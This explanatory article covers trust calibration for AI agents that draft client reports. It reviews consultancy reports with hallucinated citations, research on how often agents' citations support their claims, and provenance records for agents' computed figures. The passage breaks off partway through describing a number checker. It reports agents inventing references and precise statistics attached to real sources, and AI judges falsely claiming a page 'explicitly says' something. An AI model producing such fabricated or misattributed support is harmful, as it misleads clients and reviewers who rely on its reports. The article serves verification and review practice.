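# Trust calibration for AI agents: traceability, citations and human review before client delivery

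## What calibrated trust means when an agent's work goes to a client

Calibrated trust in an AI system means relying on its output as much as its reliability on that kind of task warrants. The idea comes from research on cockpits and control rooms. It now matters to consultancies, accounting firms and law firms because they use AI to draft the documents they sell. The Management Consultancies Association, a trade body that includes Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, surveyed its members at the start of 2026. According to Raconteur, 76% reported using AI for research and information gathering, around 69% for data analysis and about two thirds for written content.

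An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as search, code and files, with little human input between steps. When a consultant gives it the brief for a market report, the agent typically breaks the brief into questions, runs searches, opens some of the results, copies numbers into a file, writes and runs code to calculate growth rates and market shares, drafts the text, and attaches citations. An error can enter at any of these steps and still look like correct work in the finished text. For example, a search can return last year's edition of a dataset, the code can drop rows with missing values, or a citation can describe a source that the agent never opened or that does not exist.

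The client sees only the finished document or analysis that it may act on, not the searches, code or discarded drafts behind it. Its staff could look up the public sources, but they usually hired the firm because they lacked the time or expertise for the research, and some sources, such as interview notes, are in the firm's own files. So the client depends on the firm's checking before delivery, and arguably a good part of the fee pays for it.

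### Trust, reliance and automation bias

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. "Agent" here means any person or machine that acts on someone's behalf. Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, so either can occur without the other. For example, a partner who has doubts about a draft may still release it because the client is waiting.

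Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. For a deliverable, the behaviour that results from this trust matters most. Overreliance means accepting wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting or redoing sound work. Newspapers write about overreliance, but under-reliance mostly goes unnoticed because a consultant who spends a day rebuilding a correct spreadsheet by hand produces the same numbers.

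Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on it in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They distinguish errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm, from errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice. They found the bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that training and instructions don't prevent it. They also linked complacency, the related habit of monitoring a machine too little, to situations where other tasks compete for a person's attention, as they often do the day before a deadline. Most of this evidence comes from monitoring tasks and decision aids, so applying it to someone reading a 200-page draft is an inference, though a plausible one.

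### Why trust has to go by kind of task

A single level of trust for a whole agent is nearly always wrong, because the agent isn't equally good at everything it does. Lee and See define resolution as how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. Someone whose confidence barely changes between a task the system does well and one it does badly has poor resolution. Specificity is the degree to which trust applies to a particular function or moment instead of to the system in general.

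Take some invented numbers. Suppose an agent gets 2% of its calculations wrong and 14% of its citations. A firm that tests it on an equal mix will record an error rate of 8%, and a reviewer who goes by that figure will check the calculations too hard and the citations far too lightly. The average is accurate and useless for both jobs. (It also goes out of date whenever the vendor changes the underlying model, which is where the "particular moment" comes in.)

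Clerical-looking tasks are probably the easiest to misjudge, and the best-documented public case turned on one.

### Two reports that clients paid for

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations commissioned Deloitte to review the IT system behind the Targeted Compliance Framework, which automates penalties for people on welfare. On 1 July 2025, three days before the final report was due, an official emailed Deloitte a list of problems in the footnotes. Nine entries concerned broken links and three concerned page numbers, and the official described them all as "initial formatting issues", according to correspondence later released under freedom-of-information law (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, 2025). The official had tested whether links opened, but the department reasonably left it to Deloitte to check that the cited books existed.

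An outsider, the University of Sydney academic Christopher Rudge, noticed the errors by luck when he came across a citation to a book by the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford. He had never heard of the book and said it "sounded preposterous" (Fortune, 2025). On 22 August a journalist asked the department about this and other references. Deloitte answered the same day that the errors were "limited to the footnotes and Reference list only". Five days later the journalist asked about a quotation from a federal court judge, which Deloitte had cited to paragraphs 25 and 26 of orders that had no such paragraphs. Deloitte eventually rewrote its summary of that court case as well, so its first assurance to the client had been wrong.

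The department also checked the footnotes itself, marking each "Accurate" or "Review required". It marked interview records as accurate and noted that they are "held on file and not publicly available", so no outside reader can repeat that check.

Six footnotes in Deloitte's report had cited various pages of one nonexistent Crawford book, and Deloitte corrected all six by citing the same real book chapter, without page numbers. This repairs citation validity, because the source exists and a reader can open it. But citation support requires the source to say what the claim says, and it is hard to believe that six separate sentences had rested on a chapter Deloitte substituted afterwards. Deloitte had also given the wrong title for an article by Terry Carney, a welfare-law scholar, and the academic who complained to the journalist thought that Carney argued against the position Deloitte cited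 him for. Deloitte called the conflict "largely academic in nature".

The number of bad references depends on the definition. Shmatko, Esau and Cui (2025), in *Deloitte's Citation Situation & GPTZero's Citation Solution*, found issues with more than 30 of the 141 citations. They count 19 as hallucinated, meaning invented by a language model, though their table lists 20. They say the department counted more than 50 suspect citations, but it used broader criteria, flagging wrong years and superseded editions as well as missing works. The department also traced one of the 20, an accounting article, to a real paper whose title and author names Deloitte had garbled. Shmatko, Esau and Cui write for GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text and checking citations, and their article also advertises that software.

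A second release by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) is more informative about the cause of the errors than the press coverage. Deloitte had agreed with the department to use AI tools on the IT code. It had also used generative AI for publishing tasks, namely summarising a legal case and completing and formatting citations, and it conceded that these tools had likely contributed to the errors. No one in the released letters complains about the code analysis or reports having checked it. As far as the letters show, Deloitte's staff gave AI a few narrow tasks and never handed the whole report to an agent, which would do the same tasks with fewer people watching each one.

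Reports disagree about how much Deloitte refunded. Raconteur gives A$440,000, but that was roughly the fee. CFO Dive found the figure in the government's procurement register as the original value of the contract, and a department spokesperson told the outlet that Deloitte had refunded over A$97,000. This fits the department's letter of 8 September, which asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the fee. Raconteur's error is a good example of a misattributed figure, meaning a real number reported for the wrong experiment, metric, period or entity. A check that only confirms the number appears somewhere in a source would miss this error.

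In an apology on 14 October, the chief executive of Deloitte Australia took responsibility for a failure to follow "appropriate review and oversight processes" (Deloitte, 2025). The firm stands by its findings and recommendations, and the department told CFO Dive that the substance of the review still holds. They may well be right, but both have an interest in defending the review.

The other paid report is a health workforce plan for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. A November story in Fortune (2025) describes a 526-page document released that May. Raconteur puts its cost at C$1.6 million and credits The Independent, a Canadian outlet, with finding at least four nonexistent citations about six months after release. Four is a minimum, because the count comes from reporters' searches and not from an audit of the whole reference list. The province then asked Deloitte to verify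 every citation, according to *Další „bod“ pro halucinující umělou inteligenci*, an article in the Czech business publication Hospodářské noviny that describes the four more loosely as wrong or nonexistent. AB magazine, published by the accountancy body ACCA, reports that Deloitte acknowledged errors in both the Australian and the Canadian report and submitted amended versions.

### Reports the firms published themselves

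Consulting firms also publish research that no client commissioned, to attract business. They may well check it less than paid work, so the cases below are weaker evidence about client deliverables than the headlines suggest.

EY Canada published a 44-page report on fraud in loyalty programmes in late 2025. In *Chasing the Hallucinations*, published in May 2026, GPTZero checked the report's sources one by one. It counted 16 hallucinated citations out of 27, according to its news release, quoted in Going Concern's *EY Gets Busted and Yeets Cybersecurity Report Littered With AI Hallucinations*. EY took the report down and said that it was reviewing how the report came to be published and that no client project was involved, according to The Indian Express' *EY withdraws report over AI hallucination errors, fake data and citations*. The withdrawal is consistent with GPTZero's count but does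 not confirm it. For at least one entry it labels hallucinated, GPTZero notes that the publisher may have removed the article.

Two of GPTZero's smaller findings matter more for agents than the total does. EY's source list cites a nonexistent McKinsey report, and the same citation appears word for word in a blog post six months older, so EY's writers, or their software, apparently copied something another person or program had made up. An agent that searches the web can make the same mistake. EY also wrote on one page that fraud attacks had risen 89% since 2019, and on another that they had risen 89% from 2018 to 2019, which is closer to what the source supports.

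KPMG's case has the best outside confirmation. GPTZero reported in mid-2026 that only 5 of the 45 citations in KPMG's October 2025 report on AI agents and customer experience pointed accurately to real sources. Of the other 40, 28 gave paraphrased titles or fake details for a source that does exist, and 12 were too vague or flawed to verify, according to the breakdown that Going Concern quotes. The Financial Times verified the errors, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*. Stronger evidence came from UBS, the UK's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London, which all disputed what KPMG had written about their own use of AI. KPMG withdrew the report, and The Indian Express quotes its statement that it expects staff to apply "human oversight to validate content".

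GPTZero also found as many as 15 fictitious citations and case studies in an Accenture paper on AI and African development, Cawley (2026) reported in November 2026 in *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations*. The paper has 89 sources, according to *Pinsamt för hela konsultbranschen*, an article in the Swedish business publication Dagens PS, and Accenture's African arm had published it a year earlier with researchers at IE University in Madrid. Accenture blames human error, denies that AI hallucinations were the cause, and is correcting the paper. GPTZero says its analysis doesn't prove that AI wrote the text. Whatever their cause, some of the mistakes are easy to confirm. For example, the paper lists Ghana as 47th in an index of governments' readiness for AI, but the index's publisher ranked it 141st.

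eWeek's *GPTZero Flags Suspected AI Content and False Citations in PwC Reports* says the Financial Times again verified a similar finding, this time about four reports from PwC Middle East. The list now includes all of the Big Four, but it can't be used to calculate an error rate, because GPTZero uses software to search for public reports with bad citations and publishes the ones it finds. Dagens PS makes the same point about its own table of cases. Someone outside the firm found the errors in every case, but a table of known cases can't show how many errors the firms caught in time.

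### A market report due in two days

Suppose a consultancy has promised a client a report on a market the client is thinking of entering. An agent has written the draft, which contains 60 claims cited to outside sources and 40 figures, such as growth rates and market shares, that the agent computed with its own code. The report is due in two days.

If each of those 100 items had a 1% chance of being wrong, and errors were independent, the chance of an error-free report would be $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. At a 5% error rate, it would be 0.6%. Real errors cluster, as with the six footnotes citing one imaginary book. For the same average number of errors, clustering makes an error-free report more likely, but reports that do have errors have more of them on average. Checking every item by hand, at an assumed ten minutes each, would take one person almost 17 hours, or slightly more than two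 working days, not including the time to check that the report makes sense as a whole.

So the firm needs to make checking less work and decide where to focus it. The first step is traceability, which means that a reader can follow each claim back to the source or computation it rests on. A reader traces the 60 claims through their citations and the 40 figures through the work record, the stored log of the agent's actions, inputs, code, intermediate files and outputs. Software then checks both for problems such as dead links and numbers that don't match their source. Human reviewers check what the software flags and as much of the rest as time allows, though they will miss some of the errors in what they review. The last step is sign-off, when a named person records approval of the report for release. Under most professional rules, that person can't pass responsibility for its contents to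 the agent.

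## Citations to outside sources: how they are made and how often they hold

The 60 cited claims in the market report look alike, each followed by a number or a link, but the agent may have produced those citations in quite different ways. The method affects which errors a reviewer should expect.

### How a citation gets attached to a claim

When a language model writes a citation from memory, it generates the author, title and web address the same way it generates the rest of its text, and nothing guarantees that the source exists. Walters and Wilder (2023) found that GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%, according to the literature review in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026).

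Models with a search tool may still invent web addresses. Rao and colleagues collected dead links from four OpenAI models that had web search and looked them up in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. The archive had no copy of any of them. A model that copies addresses from search results should occasionally cite a real page that has since disappeared, so these four were probably writing some addresses from memory. The researchers couldn't see inside the systems to confirm this.

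In retrieval-augmented generation, software first fetches documents and the model cites them as it writes. If the software only permits citations to documents it has fetched, every cited source exists. However, *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports that Van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined the inner workings of such a model and found that it can cite a passage without having taken the statement from it. For example, the model can write what it learned about a market in training and cite a fetched report as the source.

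Some systems draft first and look for sources afterwards. A citation added this way guarantees only that the software found a page that seemed to match the claim, not that the claim came from that page. Deloitte did much the same when it replaced citations to an imaginary book in six sentences with citations to one real book chapter. According to *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), Saxena and colleagues (2025) compared citing during writing with citing afterwards and found a trade-off between how many claims get a citation and how many of the citations are correct.

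A system can also return the exact location of a passage. Anthropic's Citations API, a programming interface for its Claude models, gives the passage's character positions in the source document. A cruder method is to ask the model for a word-for-word quote and have ordinary software search the source for it. Either way, the reader knows that the passage exists and where to find it, but still has to judge whether it supports the whole claim.

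### Validity, relevance and support

Deloitte's corrected footnotes had citation validity but doubtful citation support. Topical relevance falls between the two and means that the source covers the same subject as the claim. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that calls a Taylor series, a tool for approximating functions, "a finite sum of terms" and links to a calculus textbook. The link works and the page covers Taylor series but defines them as infinite sums, so the citation is valid and relevant but doesn't support the claim.

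Researchers often define support by a standard called "attributable to identified sources", from Rashkin and colleagues' *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2023). A statement meets the standard if an ordinary reader, seeing it in context, would agree with the sentence "According to this source, [statement]". Annotators first check that they can understand the statement, then whether the source supports everything in it. They don't check whether the statement is true, so a claim that accurately repeats an error on a web page passes, and even a true claim fails if the cited page doesn't support it.

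Two ratios turn these judgements into scores for a whole report:

$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{claims needing a citation that their citations fully support}}{\text{claims needing a citation}}$$

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{\text{citations that support at least part of their claim}}{\text{all citations}}$$

Definitions of citation precision and recall vary a little between studies. The ones used here follow the judging instructions in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which count a claim that needs a citation and has none as zero for recall. If 60 claims need citations and an agent cites 30 of them, all correctly, its precision is 100% and its recall is 50%. *DREAM* (2026) gives near-zero citation scores to two open-source research agents, mainly because they rarely cite anything. One ran on Claude Opus 4.6, a strong model, so the software around the model evidently matters too.

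### The PwC study

Onweller and colleagues work at PwC. In May 2026 they published a test of 14 models on 130 research questions from two public benchmarks, DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp. (The success rates they report are all multiples of one thirtieth, so each model may have received only 30 of the questions.)

Every model ran inside an agent with web search, which wrote a report with links in the text. A parser, meaning a rule-based program with no language model in it, then split the report into sentences and paired each sentence with its citations. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the parser also assigned it to the preceding sentences that had none. Software fetched the cited pages and ran three checks on each pair:

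- Link Works passes if the address returns readable content.
- Relevant Content passes if a language model judges that the page is on the same topic as the sentence.
- Fact Check passes if a language model finds the sentence's facts, numbers and dates supported by the page. It fails if the page contradicts them or lacks them, or if the model is uncertain.

The researchers calibrated the Fact Check by reading 50 to 100 of the model's judgements themselves.

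For the 11 commercial models, 94% to 100% of links worked and 81% to 96% of cited pages were relevant. The share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.4 had only one failed link in 2,159, yet its support rate was 48%. Newer versions weren't reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54%, compared with 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. The three open models produced a cited report for only 17% to 40% of questions.

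Onweller and colleagues then varied the maximum number of tool calls, meaning searches, page visits and similar steps, for two of the models. Support fell as the limit rose:

| Maximum tool calls | 2 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, support (%) | 78.6 | 45.9 | 43.0 | 38.0 | 35.5 | 37.2 | 16.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, support (%) | 80.0 | 74.4 | 69.2 | 61.2 | 61.7 | 58.7 | 57.9 |

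The average fall was 42 percentage points, while links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues suspect information overload, in which a model that has to combine more passages mixes up which fact came from which page. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) reports that a small model's citations held up better when it saw 1,500 characters of each source instead of 400. An agent working with 100 sources may well use less of each.

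The exact numbers in the table deserve less weight than the direction of change. The percentages for Claude Opus 4.6 could have come from samples of fewer than 50 sentence–citation pairs at every setting, though larger samples could also produce them. GPT-5.4's fall is too large to be noise, but a difference as small as the one between 61.2% and 58.7% is probably not meaningful.

### Are the support scores too low?

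For the relevance check, Onweller and colleagues cut each page to its first 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. If they did the same for the Fact Check, a number on page 12 of a PDF would count as missing and the support scores would be too low. They don't mention a cut for the Fact Check, and their pseudo-code passes the same stored page text to both checks, which is consistent with cutting the text for both or only for the relevance check.

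Both models scored about 80% with two tool calls, so a cut can't have lowered scores by more than about 20 points at that depth. A cut also applies at every depth, so it could explain the decline only if longer searches led to longer documents. That is possible, but it seems unlikely to explain a drop from 79% to 17%.

The pairing of sentences with citations seems to me a likelier source of bias than the cut, so it's worth spelling out.

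The check scores each sentence–citation pair separately. If a sentence cites one source for a market's size and another for its growth rate, neither page contains both facts, so the sentence can fail twice even though both citations are correct. Sentences that inherit a citation from the end of the passage can fail in a similar way. An agent that searches for longer probably cites more sources per sentence, so part of the measured decline could come from the scoring.

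Leung and colleagues, also at PwC, tested eight language models as judges on 624 sentence–citation pairs, many with planted errors. Human reviewers had checked all the correct answers used for scoring. At judging whether a citation supported its sentence, the best model had an F1 score of 0.75, where 1 is perfect, and the differences between models were within the margin of error. Of the 624 citations, 115 were good. If the best model wrongly rejected as many citations as it wrongly accepted, it rejected about 29 of the 115 good ones and accepted about 29 of the 509 bad ones. A judge with these error rates would rate 68% of citations as supported in a set where 90% were sound.

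Leung and colleagues deliberately made their test hard, so judges probably do better on ordinary reports. Judges can also be too lenient. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), researchers swapped the correct page of a legal citation for a wrong one. In roughly two thirds of the cases where GPT-5 missed the swap, its explanation included the claim that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that wasn't there.

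These problems make 39% to 77% a rough range, and actual support is probably somewhat higher. But the gap between working links and supported facts is too wide for these problems to fully explain.

### Why other studies report different numbers

Rao and colleagues, whose study appeared in April 2026, asked only whether the cited address exists. They requested each page and searched the Wayback Machine for the ones that failed. If the archive had a copy, they classified the link as stale, and otherwise as invented. Across ten systems, 5% to 18% of addresses didn't work and 3% to 13% were apparently invented. (Their abstract gives a total of 53,090 addresses, but the counts for the ten systems add up to about 23,300.)

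Of the two research agents in the study, Google's, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, invented 13.3% of the addresses it cited, and OpenAI's invented 3.5%. About two thirds of the OpenAI agent's dead links had once led to real pages. Rao and colleagues call their rates of invented addresses lower bounds, but they also count a real page as invented if the archive never copied it, which raises the rates.

These failure rates are higher than PwC's 0% to 6% for commercial models, even though both studies used questions from DeepResearch Bench. Rao and colleagues tested older models, and on that benchmark they used reports that others had collected earlier, so the links had more time to break. PwC ran its own agent and fetched pages with software that can handle more complex websites. PwC was stricter in one respect, because it counted blocked pages as failures while Rao and colleagues excluded them. Neither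 rate conflicts with PwC's support scores, since a working link can lead to a page that doesn't support the claim.

*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from the search company Perplexity, has a "citation quality" score that mostly measures whether a report cites the right primary sources, not how often its citations support its claims. Experts wrote a marking scheme for each of 100 research tasks, with about five criteria on citations. A report that cites a news article for a company's revenue could lose marks for not citing the company's accounts, even if the article has the correct number. Perplexity's own product had both the highest citation quality score with the criteria weighted by importance (64.6%) and the highest unweighted pass rate (76.0%). Perplexity also selected the tasks from its users' requests.

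*DRACO* also shows how much a score can depend on the judge. The same reports from the top system scored 70.5% overall with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 50.4% with GPT-5.2. The ranking of the systems barely changed, so the scores are more useful for choosing between agents than for predicting how many citations in a draft will fail.

Some published figures are much more favourable. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes DeepResearch Bench's automatic measure of whether cited sources substantiate the claims. Rao and colleagues report results on this measure of 78% to 94% across systems. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues (2026) found insufficient support for only about 11% of 98,020 claims.

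The unit of counting probably explains some of this. Xu and colleagues split text into "atomic" claims with one fact each, whereas PwC judged whole sentences. If each fact has an 89% chance of support and the facts are independent, a sentence with three facts has a 70% chance of full support. Whole answers do worse still. In a 2025 study of medical questions by Wu and colleagues, about 30% of individual statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked support, but 50% to 90% of complete responses from seven models weren't fully supported, according to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*

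### Models released since mid-2026

*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 222 medical questions. Each model received the same sections from four clinical guidelines and had to attach a word-for-word quote to every claim. Software checked whether each quote appeared in the cited section, and a language model judged whether the quote alone supported the claim.

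Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quote to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1% of them. Nearly all the others had partial support. For example, a claim might give a dose and the age group it applies to, while the quote gives only the dose. When the researchers searched the same sections for better quotes, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%, so most of what Claude Opus 5 wrote had a basis in the guidelines. Other models chose better quotes. Those from Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, fully supported 73.5% of its claims.

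GPT-5 Mini came top in the medical test with 78.3%, although it had the lowest support score of any commercial model in PwC's test. The tasks have little in common, since models in the medical test answer a question from a few supplied pages, while those in PwC's test search the open web for a long report. A firm choosing a model for market reports shouldn't rely on its score in a medical test, or the other way round.

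Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked six OpenAI and Anthropic systems, including GPT-6 Astra, whether anyone had already studied a given research question, then checked their claims about the papers they cited against the papers themselves. On questions from newly accepted papers, 34 of the 43 claims that an earlier paper had fully or nearly answered the question were wrong. The cited papers were real and on a related topic, but differed from the question in several important ways. A similar error in a market report would be citing a study of a neighbouring country as if it covered the country in question.

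Zyskind chose questions that were still open, where close matches are rare, so 34 out of 43 isn't a general error rate. More usefully, the models rejected 31 of those 34 claims when he asked them to check the papers separately, so they could usually recognize the errors but still made them while writing. Neither study repeats PwC's test on the newer models, so it is still unclear how often those models' citations hold up in long web research reports.

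### Where the errors enter

Many research agents are really several agents working together. A searcher finds pages and extracts or summarises their content, a researcher turns this into notes, and an orchestrator writes the final report from the notes. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, studied three open-source systems of this kind. They compared each agent's output with the input that this agent had received, which shows where an error began. They distinguish four errors:

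- hallucination, where nothing in the input supports the sentence
- reliance on input that had no citation
- output that drops its citations altogether
- output that keeps some of the citations it needs and loses others

In Nvidia's AI-Q system, extracts from a single page were wrong in 3.8% of cases, summaries that combined several pages in 62.0%, and the researcher's notes in 70.8%. The orchestrator, which ran on a stronger model, made mistakes in 30.9% of its sentences, but 84.7% of the errors in the final reports were traced to it. About 70% of those errors were citation mistakes and the rest were hallucinations.

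Part of that 84.7% comes from the method, because the tracing starts with the final report and stops at the first agent where it finds an error. If the researcher's note was wrong and the orchestrator then lost a citation, only the orchestrator's mistake counts. A language model did the judging here too, and it matched the human verdict on 76% of 50 test sentences.

Citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. MS-Agent sometimes cited the ID of an internal note instead of the source, which is useless to a client. TrajectoryKit ran on a much smaller model, and 95% of its errors were hallucinations. It often invented a precise statistic and attached it to a real source that didn't contain it. This is probably the worst kind of error for a consultancy, because a precise number with a working link looks like careful research.

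Hirsch and colleagues also tried two repairs on AI-Q. One gave the orchestrator the original extracts instead of the researcher's notes, and the other told it not to use information without a citation. Each raised recall from about 64% to 70%. The standard errors are 3 to 4 points, so the gain could partly be luck, but both repairs are easy to make. The extracts also raised precision from 87.6% to 94.1%.

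### The 60 claims, and what a checkable citation contains

Suppose each of the 60 claims in the market report has one citation, and the agent performs like the best model in PwC's test, whose citations supported the claim 77% of the time. About 14 of the 60 citations would then not support their claims. Software that tests links would flag about one, and a relevance check would flag two or three. With the weakest commercial model, about 37 citations would not support their claims, but the link test would again flag one at most. The firm therefore couldn't use the link test to distinguish between the two drafts.

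Some of the 14 failed claims will be true, with their support on another page or further down in a document that the judge read badly. But someone has to find that support before delivery, and a bare link to a 200-page PDF makes this slow.

A citation that a reviewer can check quickly contains the exact passage, its location, the version of the source and the date the agent read it. The passage should cover every part of the claim. For a claim that a country's freight volumes grew by 4% in 2025, the quote or table extract has to show the number, the country, the year and that the growth is in volume rather than revenue. The location, such as a page, table and row, lets the reviewer read the surrounding text, which might restrict the figure to road freight.

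The version matters because statistical offices revise their figures and publishers issue new editions under the same title. The access date shows which version of a web page the agent saw, but the page may no longer exist when the reviewer looks for it. A quarter of the web pages that existed between 2013 and 2023 have since disappeared, according to a Pew Research Center study that Rao and colleagues cite. So the agent should also save a copy of each page when it reads it, and the firm should keep that copy with the report.

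## Tracing figures and findings to the agent's own record of work

A reviewer can use a saved copy of a web page to check a claim that repeats something on the page. But the agent computed 40 figures in the market report itself, and saved pages aren't enough to check those because no outside source contains them.

Suppose the report is about refrigerated transport, and the draft says that revenue in this market grew by 6.0% a year from 2020 to 2025. The agent downloaded a table from the national statistical office, cleaned it, arrived at revenue of €1.84 billion in 2020 and €2.46 billion in 2025, and calculated

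$$\left(\frac{2.46}{1.84}\right)^{1/5} - 1 \approx 0.060.$$

The agent should cite the table, but the 6.0% figure doesn't appear in it. To check the figure, a reviewer would have to repeat the calculation, guessing which rows the agent added up, whether it adjusted for inflation and how it handled companies with missing data.

*Paper Pilot* (2026), a design for a system that drafts scientific papers, separates "literature evidence", which supports claims about other people's work, from "artifact evidence", which supports claims about the paper's own calculations. For each reported number, the system would store the code version, a hash of the data, the random seed, the software environment, the logs and the outputs. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it almost certainly changes if even one digit in the file changes. The seed only matters for calculations that use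 random numbers, such as a simulated forecast. The designers haven't built this part yet, but the list is sensible. For a market report, the firm should also store the intermediate files, such as the cleaned table, and link each sentence to the exact result it reports.

### The provenance of one figure

Provenance is the record of which inputs and steps produced a given result. In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV, a standard for recording provenance. Its three basic building blocks are entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing, such as a dataset, a chart or a sentence. An activity happens over time and uses or generates entities. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software with some responsibility for an activity, so in PROV both the consultant and the AI are agents.

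W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) uses the example of a blogger who suspects an error in a newspaper's crime chart and follows the chart's provenance back to a government dataset and the man who compiled it. In the same notation, minus the prefixes that show who created each name, the 6.0% looks like this:

```
entity(revenue_table, [version="March 2026"])
entity(clean_script)
entity(clean_table)
entity(growth_script)
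entity(growth_results)
entity(sentence_14)

activity(clean)
activity(calculate)
activity(draft)

used(clean, revenue_table, -)
used(clean, clean_script, -)
wasGeneratedBy(clean_table, clean, -)
used(calculate, clean_table, -)
used(calculate, growth_script, -)
wasGeneratedBy(growth_results, calculate, -)
used(draft, growth_results, -)
wasGeneratedBy(sentence_14, draft, -)

agent(research_agent)
agent(consultant)
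wasAssociatedWith(calculate, research_agent, -)
actedOnBehalfOf(research_agent, consultant)
```

A reviewer who doubts the 6.0% starts at `sentence_14` and works backwards. The results file shows the unrounded number, and comparing the cleaned table with the original shows whether the agent dropped any companies. If the statistical office revises its table, the firm can also follow the record forwards to find every sentence that depends on the old version.

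But this record doesn't show which figure the agent took from `growth_results` when it wrote the sentence. That file probably also contains growth rates for warehousing and for freight as a whole, and if the agent had copied the warehousing rate by mistake, the record would look the same. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agent records, makes the more general point that a tool's output can influence a conclusion without supporting it. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends the 2013 PROV standard to cover work by AI agents, which the standard predates, but a longer list of steps still doesn't show whether the agent copied the right figure.

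Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, propose keeping a record for each claim, with the file and field the claim relies on, the value the agent took from there, and the result of a later check. In their example, an agent writes that a new method improved accuracy by 4.2 percentage points, while the experiment log shows a smaller gain. A program compares the two values and marks the claim as unsupported. A reviewer can then request a list of all unsupported claims instead of reading the log. For the 6.0%, the record would contain the row for refrigerated transport and the value 0.0598. Yin and colleagues designed the format but didn't test it.

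### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, measured how often agents put a real number in the wrong place. They used a public benchmark, *Into the Unknown*, in which nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent papers in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. The benchmark's creators published the agents' working files along with the papers. An AI judge failed 114 of the 135 submissions on research integrity, which sounds like fabrication on a huge scale. (The total depends heavily on the judge. On a sample of 30 submissions, a second AI judge passed 12 and the original passed 6.)

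Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. They set aside 45 that weren't results, such as settings the agent had chosen. They could trace 158 of the other 211 to the right place in the agent's files. Another 47 were misattributed, and they found no supporting source for the last 6.

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) existed in the files but referred to something else. The sample overrepresented numbers that the researchers' software could trace easily, and correcting for this lowers the share to 81%. The other 6 had no source in the files, but the agent didn't necessarily invent them. It may have taken some from earlier papers or worked them out while writing without saving the calculation.

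The mistakes follow a few patterns, and each has a plausible equivalent in a market report (the right-hand column is invented):

| What went wrong | In the agents' papers | In a market report |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | A standard deviation reported as an error rate | A median price reported as the average |
| Wrong subject | The baseline method's score reported for the new method | A competitor's margin reported for the target company |
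| Wrong aggregation | One run's value reported as the mean of three | One region's growth reported as national growth |
| Wrong condition | A result from a different experimental setup | The 2024 market share reported for 2025 |
| Unrelated number | A timing of 1.57 seconds reported as a cost multiplier of 1.57 | A row count reported as a number of customers |

The obvious automatic check is to search the agent's files for each reported number. In two test samples, this search accepted 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues sometimes call these numbers misattributed, but the percentages also include the few that had no source. Over the whole labelled set, the search accepted 208 of 211 numbers, including 50 of the 53 unsupported ones. An agent's files can contain thousands of numbers, so a wrong number can match one by chance. When the researchers made reported values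 wrong by changing their last digits, 88% of the altered values still appeared somewhere in the files.

An agent writing a market report probably produces fewer files than one running a physics simulation, so a wrong number would match something in them by coincidence less often. Misattributed figures would still match, because they are in the files by definition.

### A checker that reads the context

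Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that asks whether a number belongs to the result that the sentence describes. It uses no language model, so it gives the same answer every time. It works in six steps:

1. It extracts every number with a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent from the paper, and ignores those with only one significant digit. It also collects the words around each number, or the row label, column header and caption if the number is in a table.
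2. It lists every number in the agent's result files, together with the labels that describe it there. It leaves out the agent's notes, code and draft text, because a number in the agent's prose is no evidence that a calculation produced it.
3. It looks for values that round to the reported number. For example, 0.0598 matches a reported 6.0%. It ignores matches in large blocks of raw data.
4. It scores each match by how many words the two contexts share. If $C$ is the set of words around the claim and $E$ is the set of words describing the entry in the file, the score is

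$$s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}.$$

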